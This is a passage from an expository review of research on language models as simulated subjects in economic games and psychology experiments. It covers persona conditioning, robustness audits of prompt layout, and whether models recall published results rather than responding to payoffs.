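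Responders show the opposite pattern. Models accepted the unfair split 80% of the time and people 81%, but the trait affected them quite differently. Human acceptance changed by 76 percentage points across the scale, while the models' acceptance rose from 69% to 92% at the middle level and then fell to 75%. Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves about whether people high in the trait accept more or less often, so only the size of the human change is usable here. The researchers also ran the game without personas, but they compared only the persona runs with people.

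### Real people's traits

Invented personas may fail because they combine traits that no real person has together. To avoid this, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, gave each simulated subject the measured traits of one of 1,000 Americans. The full persona contained 21 measures, including altruism, trust, willingness to punish and dislike of having less than others, and a shorter version used six. The subjects played an ultimatum game over 100 coins with the full persona, the shorter one or none.

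They measured the gap from human play with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Zero means a perfect match, and the figures here are in hundredths:

| Model | Role | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proposer | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Responder | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
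| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responder | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responder | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

This is the best evidence that a persona can bring a model closer to people in an economic game. With the better persona for each model, the distance between model and people shrank by 58% to 69% for responders and by 14% to 33% for proposers. The models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins when they had no persona, but refused low offers more often when they had one, as people do.

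The setup gave personas an advantage, though. The temperature was 0, so without a persona the 1,000 proposers were close to one answer repeated 1,000 times, and almost any varied set of descriptions might have spread the offers out. Gemini's improvement as a proposer was less impressive than it looks from the number, because its offers moved from almost always 40 coins to a narrow cluster around 50. The human game data and the traits came from different people, so the study can test whether the simulated population plays like a human one, but not whether any simulated subject plays like the person it copies.

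Kitadai and colleagues suggest that proposers improved less because a proposer has to anticipate another player's reaction, and a list of traits doesn't help with that. But in the experiment by Ferraz and colleagues, it was the proposers whose behavior changed with the persona. The content of the personas may explain the difference. It is clear what a selfish proposer would do, but a selfish responder could take the €8 or refuse out of spite. Measures of punishment and inequality aversion bear directly on whether to refuse. If so, a persona helps when it describes the disposition behind the choice, but researchers often run the experiment because nobody knows which disposition that is.

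### Digital copies of individuals

A digital twin is a simulated subject built from one real person's data to predict that person's answers. Choi and colleagues asked 522 Koreans hypothetical questions about whether they would attend a concert or exhibition at the regular price, whether they would attend if they could choose the price, and how much they would pay. The models predicted the exact amount for 4% to 22% of people, depending on the model and the event, and got every answer right for fewer than 5%.

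Choi and colleagues describe the group-level results as reasonable. They checked whether each trait pushed the models' answers in the same direction as people's. When the models relied on their own earlier answers, the directions matched for 55% to 66% of the estimated effects, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agreement reached 72% to 86% only when the researchers inserted each person's real answers to the earlier questions, which aren't available for people who haven't taken part. The study had no runs without a persona.

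Much richer personas do help with surveys. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they heavily revised in 2026, had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played a dictator game, both roles of a trust game, a public-goods game and a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers, without seeing that person's answer to the question at hand. Two weeks later the participants repeated the tasks, which shows how consistent people are with themselves:

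| Source of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Personality traits (correlation) | Economic games (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time on the survey, so the demographic persona added almost nothing. The interviews and surveys added a lot, and they also roughly halved most of the distortions in the simulated sample as a whole, such as biased averages and too little variation. In the games they didn't reduce the error, and the simulated subjects' choices were still closer than people's to the one that earns the most money.

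Researchers often report such results as a share of people's own consistency. On that scale, the best survey result is 92%, but always predicting the most common answer to each question would score 75%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes similar figures from the earlier version of the study, with 0.83 to 0.86 for the survey and 0.66 for the games. The weakness in games has therefore persisted with a much newer model.

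Ahn and colleagues offer a way to see how much a model knows about a person. They divide person $p$'s answer to question $i$ into four parts:

$$x_{pi}=m_i+a_p+b_{pi}+e_{pi}$$

Here $m_i$ is the average human answer to the question, and $a_p$ is the person's general tendency to answer high or low. The term $b_{pi}$ is the person's stable leaning on that particular question, and $e_{pi}$ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. A model can look accurate just by getting $m_i$ right. To estimate the other parts, the researchers used a dataset in which the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variation around the average answer, 39% was noise, 6% was general tendency and 55% was stable leaning. The model captured only about a tenth of the stable leaning, while people's own earlier answers captured 58% of it.

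In another of their datasets, covering 18 studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variation around the average with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with each person's full survey record. Richer personas carry information about individuals, since the figure fell almost to zero when the researchers swapped the predictions between people. But predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than the model in all four datasets they examined. A researcher with no human data can't use that average, but it is still the right benchmark for a claim to have simulated individuals. None of the six studies that tested individual answers had reported it.

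Training GPT-4.1 further on people's answers made its simulated sample look more realistic, raising the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But its predictions for individuals became less accurate. The share of variation it explained through people's leanings on particular questions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

Ahn and colleagues also found that the model did far better on questions about support for policies than on other questions. Those leanings accounted for 13.4 points of the variation it explained on the policy questions and 0.4 on the others. This may be why the interviews of Park and colleagues helped with the survey but not with the games. People who tell their life story reveal a good deal about their politics, religion and family, but little about how they would split money with a stranger.

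### Personas as instructions

Ferraz and colleagues' personas nearly specify the model's choice, as do the one-sentence personas in Horton and colleagues' dictator games. The lowest of the five levels describes someone who puts "fairness and cooperation over personal gain", and the highest describes someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always made fair offers at the two lowest levels and never at the other three, although the middle level describes someone who balances their own interests with other people's. People's behavior changed much more gradually.

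The researchers also wrote stronger personas that explained what each trait level meant for the game, for example by telling a highly selfish responder that €8 is better than nothing. With these personas, acceptance rose with the trait in the five models they tested, whereas before it had tended to fall. But the gap between the models' acceptance rates and human rates grew in all five, so a persona can have a clear effect without making a model respond more like people.

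The models' explanations are a poor check on whether a persona has worked. As the trait level rose, the share of explanations that mentioned fairness fell from 89% to 9%. Responders' explanations followed the same trend, even though their decisions did not.

### Personas as stereotypes

A persona can also lead a model to behave as an outsider would expect from the description, which may differ from how such people behave. In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) gave models nine levels of traits from the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits. In a human study of the ultimatum game, agreeable people and people high in openness accepted unfair offers more often. Agreeable personas also accepted them more often, but in all seven models the more open personas accepted them less often.

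Their clearest example is the Milgram experiment, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. In a human study, agreeable people gave stronger shocks, perhaps because they find it hard to refuse the experimenter. Models given extremely agreeable personas quit earlier than models with no persona, and with GPT-4o all of them quit before 315 volts, the point at which the victim pounds on the wall. Zakazov and colleagues observe that the trait seemed to work as a scale from evil to good, which is a reasonable guess from the everyday meaning of "agreeable".

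Demographic labels may work in the same way. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given a full record of a person's answers had an accuracy of 0.748, twins given only that person's demographics had 0.746, and random answers had 0.629. The paper takes this as initial evidence that the twins rely mostly on demographic stereotypes. But a model that ignores most of the persona and gives the average answer would produce a similar result, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A better test is whether the simulated groups differ from each other more than the real groups do, as the selfish and unselfish proposers did.

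### Personas that override the payoffs

A persona can stop a model from responding to incentives, which is the behavior economic games are supposed to show in people. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) sets up games between an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, who each choose between a green action and its opposite. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, it is a Nash equilibrium for nobody to act green, but not for everybody to. Four small open-weight models played the games with and without a description of each role's motives, and the prompt contained either the full payoff table or only a story that implied the payoffs.

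Models with personas almost never reached equilibrium in these 12 scenarios, even when they could see every payoff. Without personas but with the payoff table, Qwen2.5-7B reached equilibrium in 65% of runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 90%. The Llama and Mistral models never reached it under any condition, so the persona can't be the only thing that keeps a model from following the payoffs.

Removing the persona also did not turn the Qwen models into reliable payoff maximizers. In the 41 scenarios where everyone acting green is an equilibrium, Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in 96% of runs with no persona and no payoff table. Adding the table cut this to 17%. A model that read the payoffs correctly should have done well in both kinds of scenario. The version without personas also included an instruction to act strategically, which may have shifted the models from habitually choosing green actions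 to habitually choosing selfish ones.

The study has no human baseline, and people asked to play an activist might ignore the points too. But a researcher can't learn how a carbon tax would change behavior from simulated subjects that choose the green action however many points it earns. Changing the payoffs while keeping the persona fixed would reveal this problem before the results are compared with people.

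## Does the result survive changes that should not matter?

Before comparing a simulated result with human results, a researcher can check whether it depends on how the prompt is laid out. A representation-level change presents the same game, payoffs and persona in a different form, for example by listing "defect" before "cooperate". If the model's behavior changes, at least part of the original result was an artifact. A design-level change alters what the researcher tells the model or how the simulation works, such as the persona's goals or the number of players. A robustness audit is a planned set of such changes.

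### One persona in three layouts

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. Both copies had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the other player's moves and adjusts accordingly. They wrote this persona as two sentences of prose, as four bullet points and as a small table, and ran each version 30 times.

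With the prose persona, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds. With the bullet points, it cooperated in 23%. The paper puts the gap at 76 percentage points. A follow-up by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), puts it at 75, with a 95% confidence interval from 62 to 88, and gives the changes for all four models:

| Model | Change in cooperation, prose to bullets (points) | Change in cooperation, prose to table (points) |
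|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The layout can determine whether a simulation appears to match people. A researcher who used bullet points would find GPT-5.2's cooperation rate within SILICA's human range of 20% to 50%, while one who used prose would find that it cooperates far more than people do. So a match with the human baseline can be an artifact of layout as easily as a mismatch can.

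The wording of the three versions differs slightly. The prose version has "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the bullets and the table make "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. This difference can't explain GPT-5.2's behavior, because the table has nearly the same words as the bullets and left cooperation at 97%. It might explain Gemini's, since the bullets and the table lowered its cooperation by the same amount.

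DeepSeek looks robust if the test only compares prose with bullets, but it lost almost 8 points with the table. A test that uses only one alternative layout or only one model is therefore weak.

Ye and colleagues also ran a single copy of each model against four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Against the program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table persona than with the prose one. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so GPT-5.2 must have always cooperated with the prose persona and always defected with the table. Yet two copies with the table persona cooperated with each other almost all the time, so testing simulated subjects one at a time can't show how sensitive a group of them will be to the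 persona's format.

Two copies of a model playing each other were usually more sensitive to the change from prose to bullets than one copy playing a program. The change shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points, averaged over the four programs, and by 75 points when two copies played each other. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek's shift was 10 points against the programs and only 1 point against a copy of itself. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction, since one player's defection affects what the other does next. That is plausible, but the prompts also differed. Models playing a program were told that their opponent follows a fixed policy, while models playing each other were told that their opponent is a model with the same kind of prompt, which may be a reason to cooperate.

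The researchers also changed the description of the game and the format in which the model saw earlier rounds. Describing the actions as cooperating "fairly" or exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points over a neutral description. Cooperation under the neutral description was therefore at most 81%, although the same prose persona had produced 98% in the first experiment, which used a different neutral description. The format of the earlier rounds mattered much less, shifting GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points.

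### Form and content

SILICA applies the same kind of test to small open-weight models. Bin Tareaf started from a standard version of each game and changed one thing at a time. The representation-level changes altered the layout of the persona, the format of the history or the order of the actions, or replaced the players' letters with names. The design-level changes included selfish and prosocial personas, moral and risk-based descriptions, an instruction to reason step by step, a lower temperature, a shorter memory and a different group size.

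Representation-level changes significantly changed behavior in 8 of 71 comparisons, and design-level changes did so in 56 of 111. These counts mostly reflect large shifts, because the altered versions had only 10 runs each, against 30 for the standard version, and Bin Tareaf corrected strictly for the number of tests. The counts also exclude comparisons in which every run had the same outcome. Counting those as stable would lower both shares.

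Changes of form rarely mattered, but a few had drastic effects. Swapping the order of the two listed actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation from 85% to 27% and Llama 3.1's by 40 points. That swap again determined whether Qwen3-14B's result fell within the human range. In the naming game, writing the persona as a table instead of a sentence cut Phi-3's rate of agreement on a name from 90% of runs to zero.

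A model's response to the content of a prompt is easier to defend than its response to the order of the options, because a researcher can include the content in the claim. Gemma 2 always cooperated when given a neutral persona and never when given a self-interested one. A researcher can report this as a result about self-interested players and then check it against how self-interested people behave. The order in which a prompt lists two actions doesn't correspond to anything about people. If Qwen3-14B cooperates 85% of the time in one order and 27% in the other, there is no reason to prefer either figure as the simulated rate of human cooperation.

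The defense doesn't cover every design-level change, though. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points, and Bin Tareaf notes that researchers would describe this instruction as neutral. Lowering the temperature adds no content either. Some of the 56 shifts are therefore as hard to excuse as a shift caused by reordering the actions.

Descriptions of the game are a borderline case. Ye and colleagues class a moralized description as a representation-level change because the payoffs stay the same, while Bin Tareaf classes it as design-level because "exploit" carries a judgment that "defect" lacks. Ye and colleagues avoid relying on this classification alone by also asking, in their audit taxonomy and report card, whether a change has a meaningful counterpart in human studies or social theory. A moralized description has one, so a shift there limits the claim to games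 described that way, whereas a large shift from changing a persona's layout, which has no such counterpart, counts against the claim itself.

### Several defensible settings

Even a careful researcher has to choose some settings without knowing which is right. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* measures how much these choices matter, using survey questions instead of games. Nine models answered in place of 85 people who had completed one questionnaire about whether the world is just and another about their feelings toward Black and white Americans. The study also varied the temperature or level of reasoning, and used three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions. This produced 252 versions of the same silicon sample, most of which would be easy to justify in a paper.

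The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, but the correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.71 across the silicon samples. Depending on the settings, a researcher could report that the two attitudes are positively related, unrelated or negatively related. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00.

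Some of this variation is noise, because each version ran only once, with at most 85 simulated subjects. If every version had the same underlying correlation, equal to their average of 0.21, chance alone would spread the estimates from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. The actual range is clearly wider, so the settings matter, but the effect of a single step in temperature is uncertain.

The study gives little support for finding settings that reproduce a known human result and then using them for a new question. Versions that matched the spread of answers on one questionnaire were not significantly more likely to match it on the other. Versions that ranked individuals better tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the questionnaires.

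Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found that research on games leaves similar choices to the researcher. Among 12 published studies, some set the temperature to 0 and others to 1, only some told the model about hypothetical payments, and only four reported how often the model failed to give a valid answer. The team then tested some of these choices on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open-weight models, which played dictator, ultimatum and public-goods games and a game about risk.

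In one test, the models picked from 21 listed amounts instead of naming any amount. This changed the average choice significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and decision (55%). Adding a persona changed it significantly in 36% of comparisons, most often for responders in the ultimatum game and least often in the public-goods game.

The 11 significant results don't all show sensitivity to form. Most of the lists went up in steps of 5. Without a list, GPT-4o was willing to accept an offer of $1 in all 100 runs, but $1 wasn't on the list, so its answer had to change when it was given one. Because its answers hardly varied, even a trivial change would count as significant. The size of each shift is more informative than the number of significant results.

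Wang and colleagues recommend a common protocol that includes using the default temperature, fixing the random seed, leaving out personas unless the research question requires them, and letting the model name its own amount. This would make studies easier to compare and repeat, but they would also share any artifact the settings produce. Fixing the seed can make a result reproducible, but it doesn't make the result less dependent on the prompt.

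Their advice on temperature also rests on finding no significant differences between settings from 0 to 1, which seems to conflict with the survey results. But the two studies measured different things, and an average choice in a game may well be less sensitive to temperature than a correlation between two questionnaires. Until somebody tests this directly, researchers need to check whether temperature affects the particular outcome they are studying.

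### People respond to wording too

One objection is that people in experiments can also react to the order of the options or the description of a game, so a model that does the same might even be more realistic. Ye and colleagues accept that all empirical methods are sensitive to something, but reply that other fields routinely check for it and simulation research does not yet. This is a good reason to do audits, but it doesn't settle whether a particular shift is an artifact.

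To settle that, a researcher has to make the same change for people and for the model. Suppose that people cooperate at a rate of $h_0$ with the original wording and $h_1$ with the new one, and that the model's rates are $m_0$ and $m_1$. The relevant quantity is

$$(m_1-m_0)-(h_1-h_0).$$

If this difference is close to zero, the model has reproduced a human response to wording, which counts in its favor. If reversing the order of the actions lowered human cooperation by 5 points and Qwen3-14B's by 58, the remaining 53 points would be an artifact. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Bin Tareaf tested their changes on people, so we don't know the human shift. But a 58-point shift from swapping two words would be extraordinary in a human experiment, so the objection that people also respond to wording would need evidence that they respond this strongly.

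Researchers cannot collect matching human data on the layout of a persona, because people bring their own goals and habits to an experiment instead of receiving them as a list. The objection therefore does not apply to persona layout, which produced the largest effect Ye and colleagues found.

Human experimenters often randomize the order of items so that the average result doesn't depend on it. A simulation can do the same, and should if the human study did. Averaging works well when the shifts are small, but averaging GPT-5.2's results for prose and bullets would give about 61% cooperation, which describes neither version and would change again if the researcher added the table.

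The comparison also has to allow for chance, because even two groups of people never give exactly the same answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility* estimates this chance difference by repeatedly drawing two random samples from its 85 participants and measuring the distance between them. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the human samples were 0.03 apart on the first questionnaire and 0.02 on the second. The silicon samples were on average 0.19 and 0.07 away from the human answers, well beyond what chance would produce.

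### Null results

A null result can also come from the prompt, so it is not necessarily safer than a positive one. In SILICA's naming game, Llama 3.1 never settled on a shared name in the standard version, but it did so in every run with a self-interested persona. Adding the persona is a design-level change, and its effect makes some sense because players earn points by matching. The model could coordinate, but the standard version did not bring out that ability.

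A null result from the audit can also be misleading. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents who discussed the regulation of AI, and measured clustering, or how much agents interacted with others who shared their view. In their first paper, making the GPT-5.2 agents active more often had no significant effect on clustering, while showing them ten posts instead of five increased it. In the follow-up, making agents active more often did increase clustering, while showing them the extra posts had no significant effect.

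The follow-up compared runs that shared a random seed, which makes small effects easier to detect and may explain why the first null result disappeared. Sharing seeds can't explain the other reversal, because the estimated effect of showing more posts itself fell from 0.030 to 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the team had stopped after the first paper, readers would have worried about the wrong setting.

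Ye and colleagues warn that a test with no significant result doesn't establish robustness. Establishing it requires an equivalence test between two versions of the simulation. SILICA uses equivalence tests to compare its simulations with human data, but its counts of 8 and 56 come from ordinary significance tests. Bin Tareaf therefore detected no change in the other 63 representation-level comparisons, but some of them may have changed.

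### Stable results that are still wrong

A result is robust if it stays the same when the prompt changes, but a robust result can easily be inaccurate, meaning that it disagrees with people.

A simulated result can be very robust and still be wrong about people, as in SILICA's public-goods game. Ten models failed to reproduce the decline in contributions seen in human experiments. No representation-level change made contributions decline in any of the 10, and in 7 of them no design-level change did either. This robustness does support a claim about the models, since the prompt is no longer a likely explanation for the mismatch.

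The one exception, Qwen3-32B, reproduced the decline in every layout, but from a starting point far below people's, so only the direction was human-like.

Getting the same answer every time is even weaker evidence, because repeating one prompt shows only that the model is consistent on that prompt. GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 of its $100 in all 100 of Wang and colleagues' dictator games, whereas people give less on average and vary widely. GPT-5.2 was also consistent, almost always cooperating when given the prose persona, but a change of layout was enough to undo this.

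Models can also be too stable. *The threat of analytic flexibility* describes a 2025 study in which Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in moral scenarios in ways that altered their meaning. People changed their judgments, while the models gave almost the same ratings. Those models would do well in an audit made up only of changes that should not matter, so an audit also needs some changes that should matter, preferably ones where researchers already know how people respond.

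## Is the model playing the game or recalling the published experiment?

Agreement with a famous experiment can also be an artifact. Language models are trained on text that includes economics papers and textbooks, which probably describe how people play the ultimatum game. If a model refuses low offers about as often as people do, it may be responding to the offers as a person would, or it may be repeating a published result. When an experiment or its results appear in a model's training data, which is called contamination, a match with the human baseline is weaker evidence that the model would also match people in an unpublished game.

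Contamination can also cause a mismatch if, as Teo suggests, models retrieve the strategic answer to a famous game. So researchers can't deal with contamination just by being more skeptical of matches.

### How often models recognize an experiment

Recognition is a model's ability to name the experiment from its instructions. It is easier to test than contamination because a researcher can ask the model and doesn't need to see its training data. The largest count comes from the September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles*. The auditors collected the instructions of 576 simulation studies from 350 papers and asked six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to infer what each simulation was about and what result to expect. Three language models judged the answers. On average, the six models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases.

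Economic games were especially easy to recognize. A study passes the Unawareness part of the audit if fewer than three of the six models identify its purpose. Among studies with enough information to judge, 37.7% passed overall, compared with 10.5% of public goods studies and none of the bargaining studies. The bargaining result rests on few studies (apparently 14), but the average model recognized about 95% of them.

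In an earlier pilot with 39 papers and older models such as GPT-4o, the recognition rate was 50.8%. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is likely, but the older models saw a different and much smaller set of instructions, so some of the increase may come from the difference in studies. Running the older models on the full set of 576 would separate the effect of capability from the effect of the studies.

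Recognition also doesn't prove contamination. Some instructions would reveal their purpose to a reader who had never heard of the experiment, for example by telling agents to show confirmation bias. And the auditors asked the models to guess the purpose, but a model told only to choose an amount may never try to guess it. The 65.2% therefore measures how often models can work out what a study is about, not how often this affects their choices.

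### Does recognition change behavior?

Bin Tareaf asked the twelve small models in SILICA, separately from the games, whether they could name each experiment. Their answers predicted none of the behavior he measured. This is only weak evidence against recall, because the models differ in many ways besides recognition, and a model could be influenced by what it has read about a game without being able to name it. A better test keeps the model the same and changes how recognizable the experiment is.

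The PIMMUR auditors tried this with a simulation of social balance theory, which holds that groups of three settle into stable patterns of friends and enemies, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original design, the prompt listed who liked whom and asked each agent whether its new opinion of another would be positive or negative. About 61% of the groups ended up balanced, and agents often mentioned the theory in their reasoning. In the auditors' redesign, 34% did. When they tested the changes separately, the one meant to hide the experiment's purpose lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points.

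But that change also meant that agents no longer received a list of relationships and had to infer them from conversation. This would make balance harder to reach even for a model whose training data didn't include the theory, so the drop is consistent with recall but doesn't establish it.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) separated playing the game from recalling the experiment more cleanly. Bose ran classic psychology experiments on language models, sometimes naming the experiment in the prompt and sometimes presenting the same task as routine. He also wrote two versions of each task, the textbook version and one with the same structure but invented content. If a model is reciting a published result, the effect should shrink when the content is new.

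One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's study of conformity. A participant says which of three lines matches a reference line, after several people working with the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the group about 37% of the time. In Bose's version, five scripted agents answer first. The other experiments in the table measure:

- framing, the tendency to prefer a sure outcome more when the prompt describes the options as gains than as losses;
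- anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, where 1 means that the estimate moves all the way to the number;
- sunk cost, the greater willingness to continue a failing project after investing in it.

The results are for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with no persona:

| Effect | People | Textbook task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | New content, unnamed | New content, named |
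|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Naming the experiment raised conformity from zero to more than twice the human rate. In its written answers, the model gave the correct line and then said it would follow the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. If Bose had run only the named version, he could have reported that the model gives in to social pressure. The unnamed version shows that it doesn't, at least in this task.

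It is less clear that the model was recalling Asch's results. The label in the prompt contains the word "conformity", which may have worked as an instruction. Bose proposes checking this by giving the model a false label, such as telling it during the line task that it is in a study of anchoring, but he hasn't done so yet. The framing effect was larger with new content than with the textbook scenario, so the model can't simply have been reproducing the textbook percentages. It may have learned the general pattern that a framing experiment is supposed to show. But with only one scenario of each kind, the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 may come from the particular stories.

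A departure from human behavior needn't involve recall either, as anchoring shows. The anchor had no effect when the model could answer correctly without it. For questions about an invented quantity, the anchor was the only number available, so using it was arguably sensible.

The most important result for persona-conditioned models comes from Llama 3.3 70B. Naming the experiment alone had almost no effect on this model. When Bose also gave it a warm, cooperative persona that was fond of group harmony, it conformed in 46% of textbook trials, close to the human rate. When strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, it conformed in only 4%. The symbol task was harder for the Llama models, so recall may not explain the whole drop. Still, a researcher who ran only the textbook version would have seen what looked like a successful simulation of agreeable people. With the same persona and the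 experiment named, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 97% of textbook trials and 86% of symbol trials, so its conformity did not depend on the familiar content.

Naming an experiment can also change which runs produce an answer at all. In another of Bose's tasks, the model divided points between members of two arbitrary groups, to see whether it would favor its own. With groups named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky, gpt-oss-120B refused in 14% of unnamed runs and 24% of named ones. Either of two personas, one agreeable and one disagreeable, brought refusals in the named runs down to about 2%. The remaining answers are therefore a different selection in each condition, and comparing them can create or hide an effect. Bose nearly missed this because his software had filed the refusals as unreadable answers. (It was looking for straight apostrophes, and the model used curly ones.)

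Recognition can evidently affect one model very strongly and another not at all. Bin Tareaf's null result doesn't show that other models are unaffected, and the audit's 65.2% is not an estimate of how many studies are invalid. Bose's tasks also differ from economic games, in which the researcher can change the payoff of a model's choice.

### Changing what pays

Changing the payoffs of a familiar game tests for recall without asking the model what it recognizes. In SILICA's ultimatum game, the proposer divides 100 points, and in the altered version a responder who refuses gets 40 instead of nothing. A player who wants points should now refuse anything below 40, accept anything above it, and be indifferent at exactly 40. People in the ordinary game tend to refuse offers below roughly a third of the total, so a model that repeats the human pattern would switch at about 30:

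| Offer | Responder who follows the payoffs | Responder who repeats the human pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 30 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Between about 30 and 40 | Refuses | Accepts |
| Above 40 | Accepts | Accepts |

Only the middle row is informative. A responder offered 37 can accept it or refuse and get 40, so accepting loses 3 points. People would presumably refuse, although SILICA has no human data on the altered game. If so, a model that accepts 37 is repeating what people did in the original game and failing to predict what they would do in this one.

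Bin Tareaf first had each model play both roles. This mostly failed as a test, because the proposers rarely made offers in the informative range, and seven of nine models never faced one as responders. A model that always offers 50 reveals nothing about how it would respond to 37. He therefore gave the responders a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50, including 30, 33, 37 and 40, with twenty games for each. He ran the schedule under both the ordinary and the altered payoffs and looked for a threshold, the highest offer that a model still refused:

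| Threshold when refusing paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Where the payoffs put it | R1-Distill |
| Higher than in the ordinary game | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Lower than in the ordinary game | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral (50 to 45) |
| Unchanged | Three models |
| At 30, with none in the ordinary game | Qwen3-32B |
| None | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 |

R1-Distill, SILICA's only reasoning-trained model, refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Bin Tareaf counts it as the only success and says Qwen2.5-7B moved in the right direction but fell short. That seems harsh, because accepting an offer of 40 pays the same as refusing it, so a threshold of 40 doesn't reduce the payoff. Unless Qwen2.5-7B was erratic at other offers, two of the twelve models chose according to the payoffs. R1-Distill's success is suggestive, but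 one model isn't enough to establish that reasoning training made the difference.

Bin Tareaf's clearest example of recall is Qwen3-32B, which refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have earned 7 and 3 points more. Its threshold is close to the human one, but it had no threshold in the ordinary game, where the human result should have been easiest to recall. It may instead have adjusted too little to the new reward for refusing. Bin Tareaf explains Qwen3-14B this way, and that model's threshold of 33 is also about a third of the total. The location of a threshold therefore can't distinguish recall from partial adjustment.

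Several of the other models don't seem to have recalled human behavior or followed the payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even an offer of 10 points when refusing would have paid 40. Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 refused nearly everything in the ordinary game, where refusing always loses money. So the test found clearer evidence of models playing the game badly than of models repeating memorized human play.

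An average refusal rate would hide all of this. On the nine scheduled offers, a perfect payoff-follower refuses the six below 40, or 67%, which is the same rate as a model that ignores the offer and refuses two times out of three. Under the altered payoffs, a model that refuses everything would appear to be responding to the new incentive, and one that accepts everything would appear stuck on the old rules. Scoring each decision by whether it was profitable doesn't fully solve the problem. A model with the human threshold of 30 goes wrong only at 33 and 37, so it makes a profitable choice on seven of the nine offers, or 78%, which is above the 70% Bin Tareaf had set as the mark of a payoff-follower. Since both scores can mislead, the researcher has to look at the choices offer by offer.

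SILICA's altered prisoner's dilemma provides better evidence of recall. In this version, cooperation has a higher payoff than defection in every round, including the last, so there is never a reason to defect. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds of every run, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of ten models showed some last-round defection of this kind. Defecting in the last round makes sense in the standard game, but here it is difficult to explain except as a pattern carried over from that game.

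### The dispute over naming conventions

Contamination is harder to test when the result is a group outcome, because no single choice is the human answer. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied a naming game with 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each interaction, two random agents each pick a name from a list of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five interactions, but the prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a group. With each of the four models tested, the whole population came to use one name, as human groups have done in laboratory versions of the game. The researchers concluded that conventions can arise among language models without central direction.

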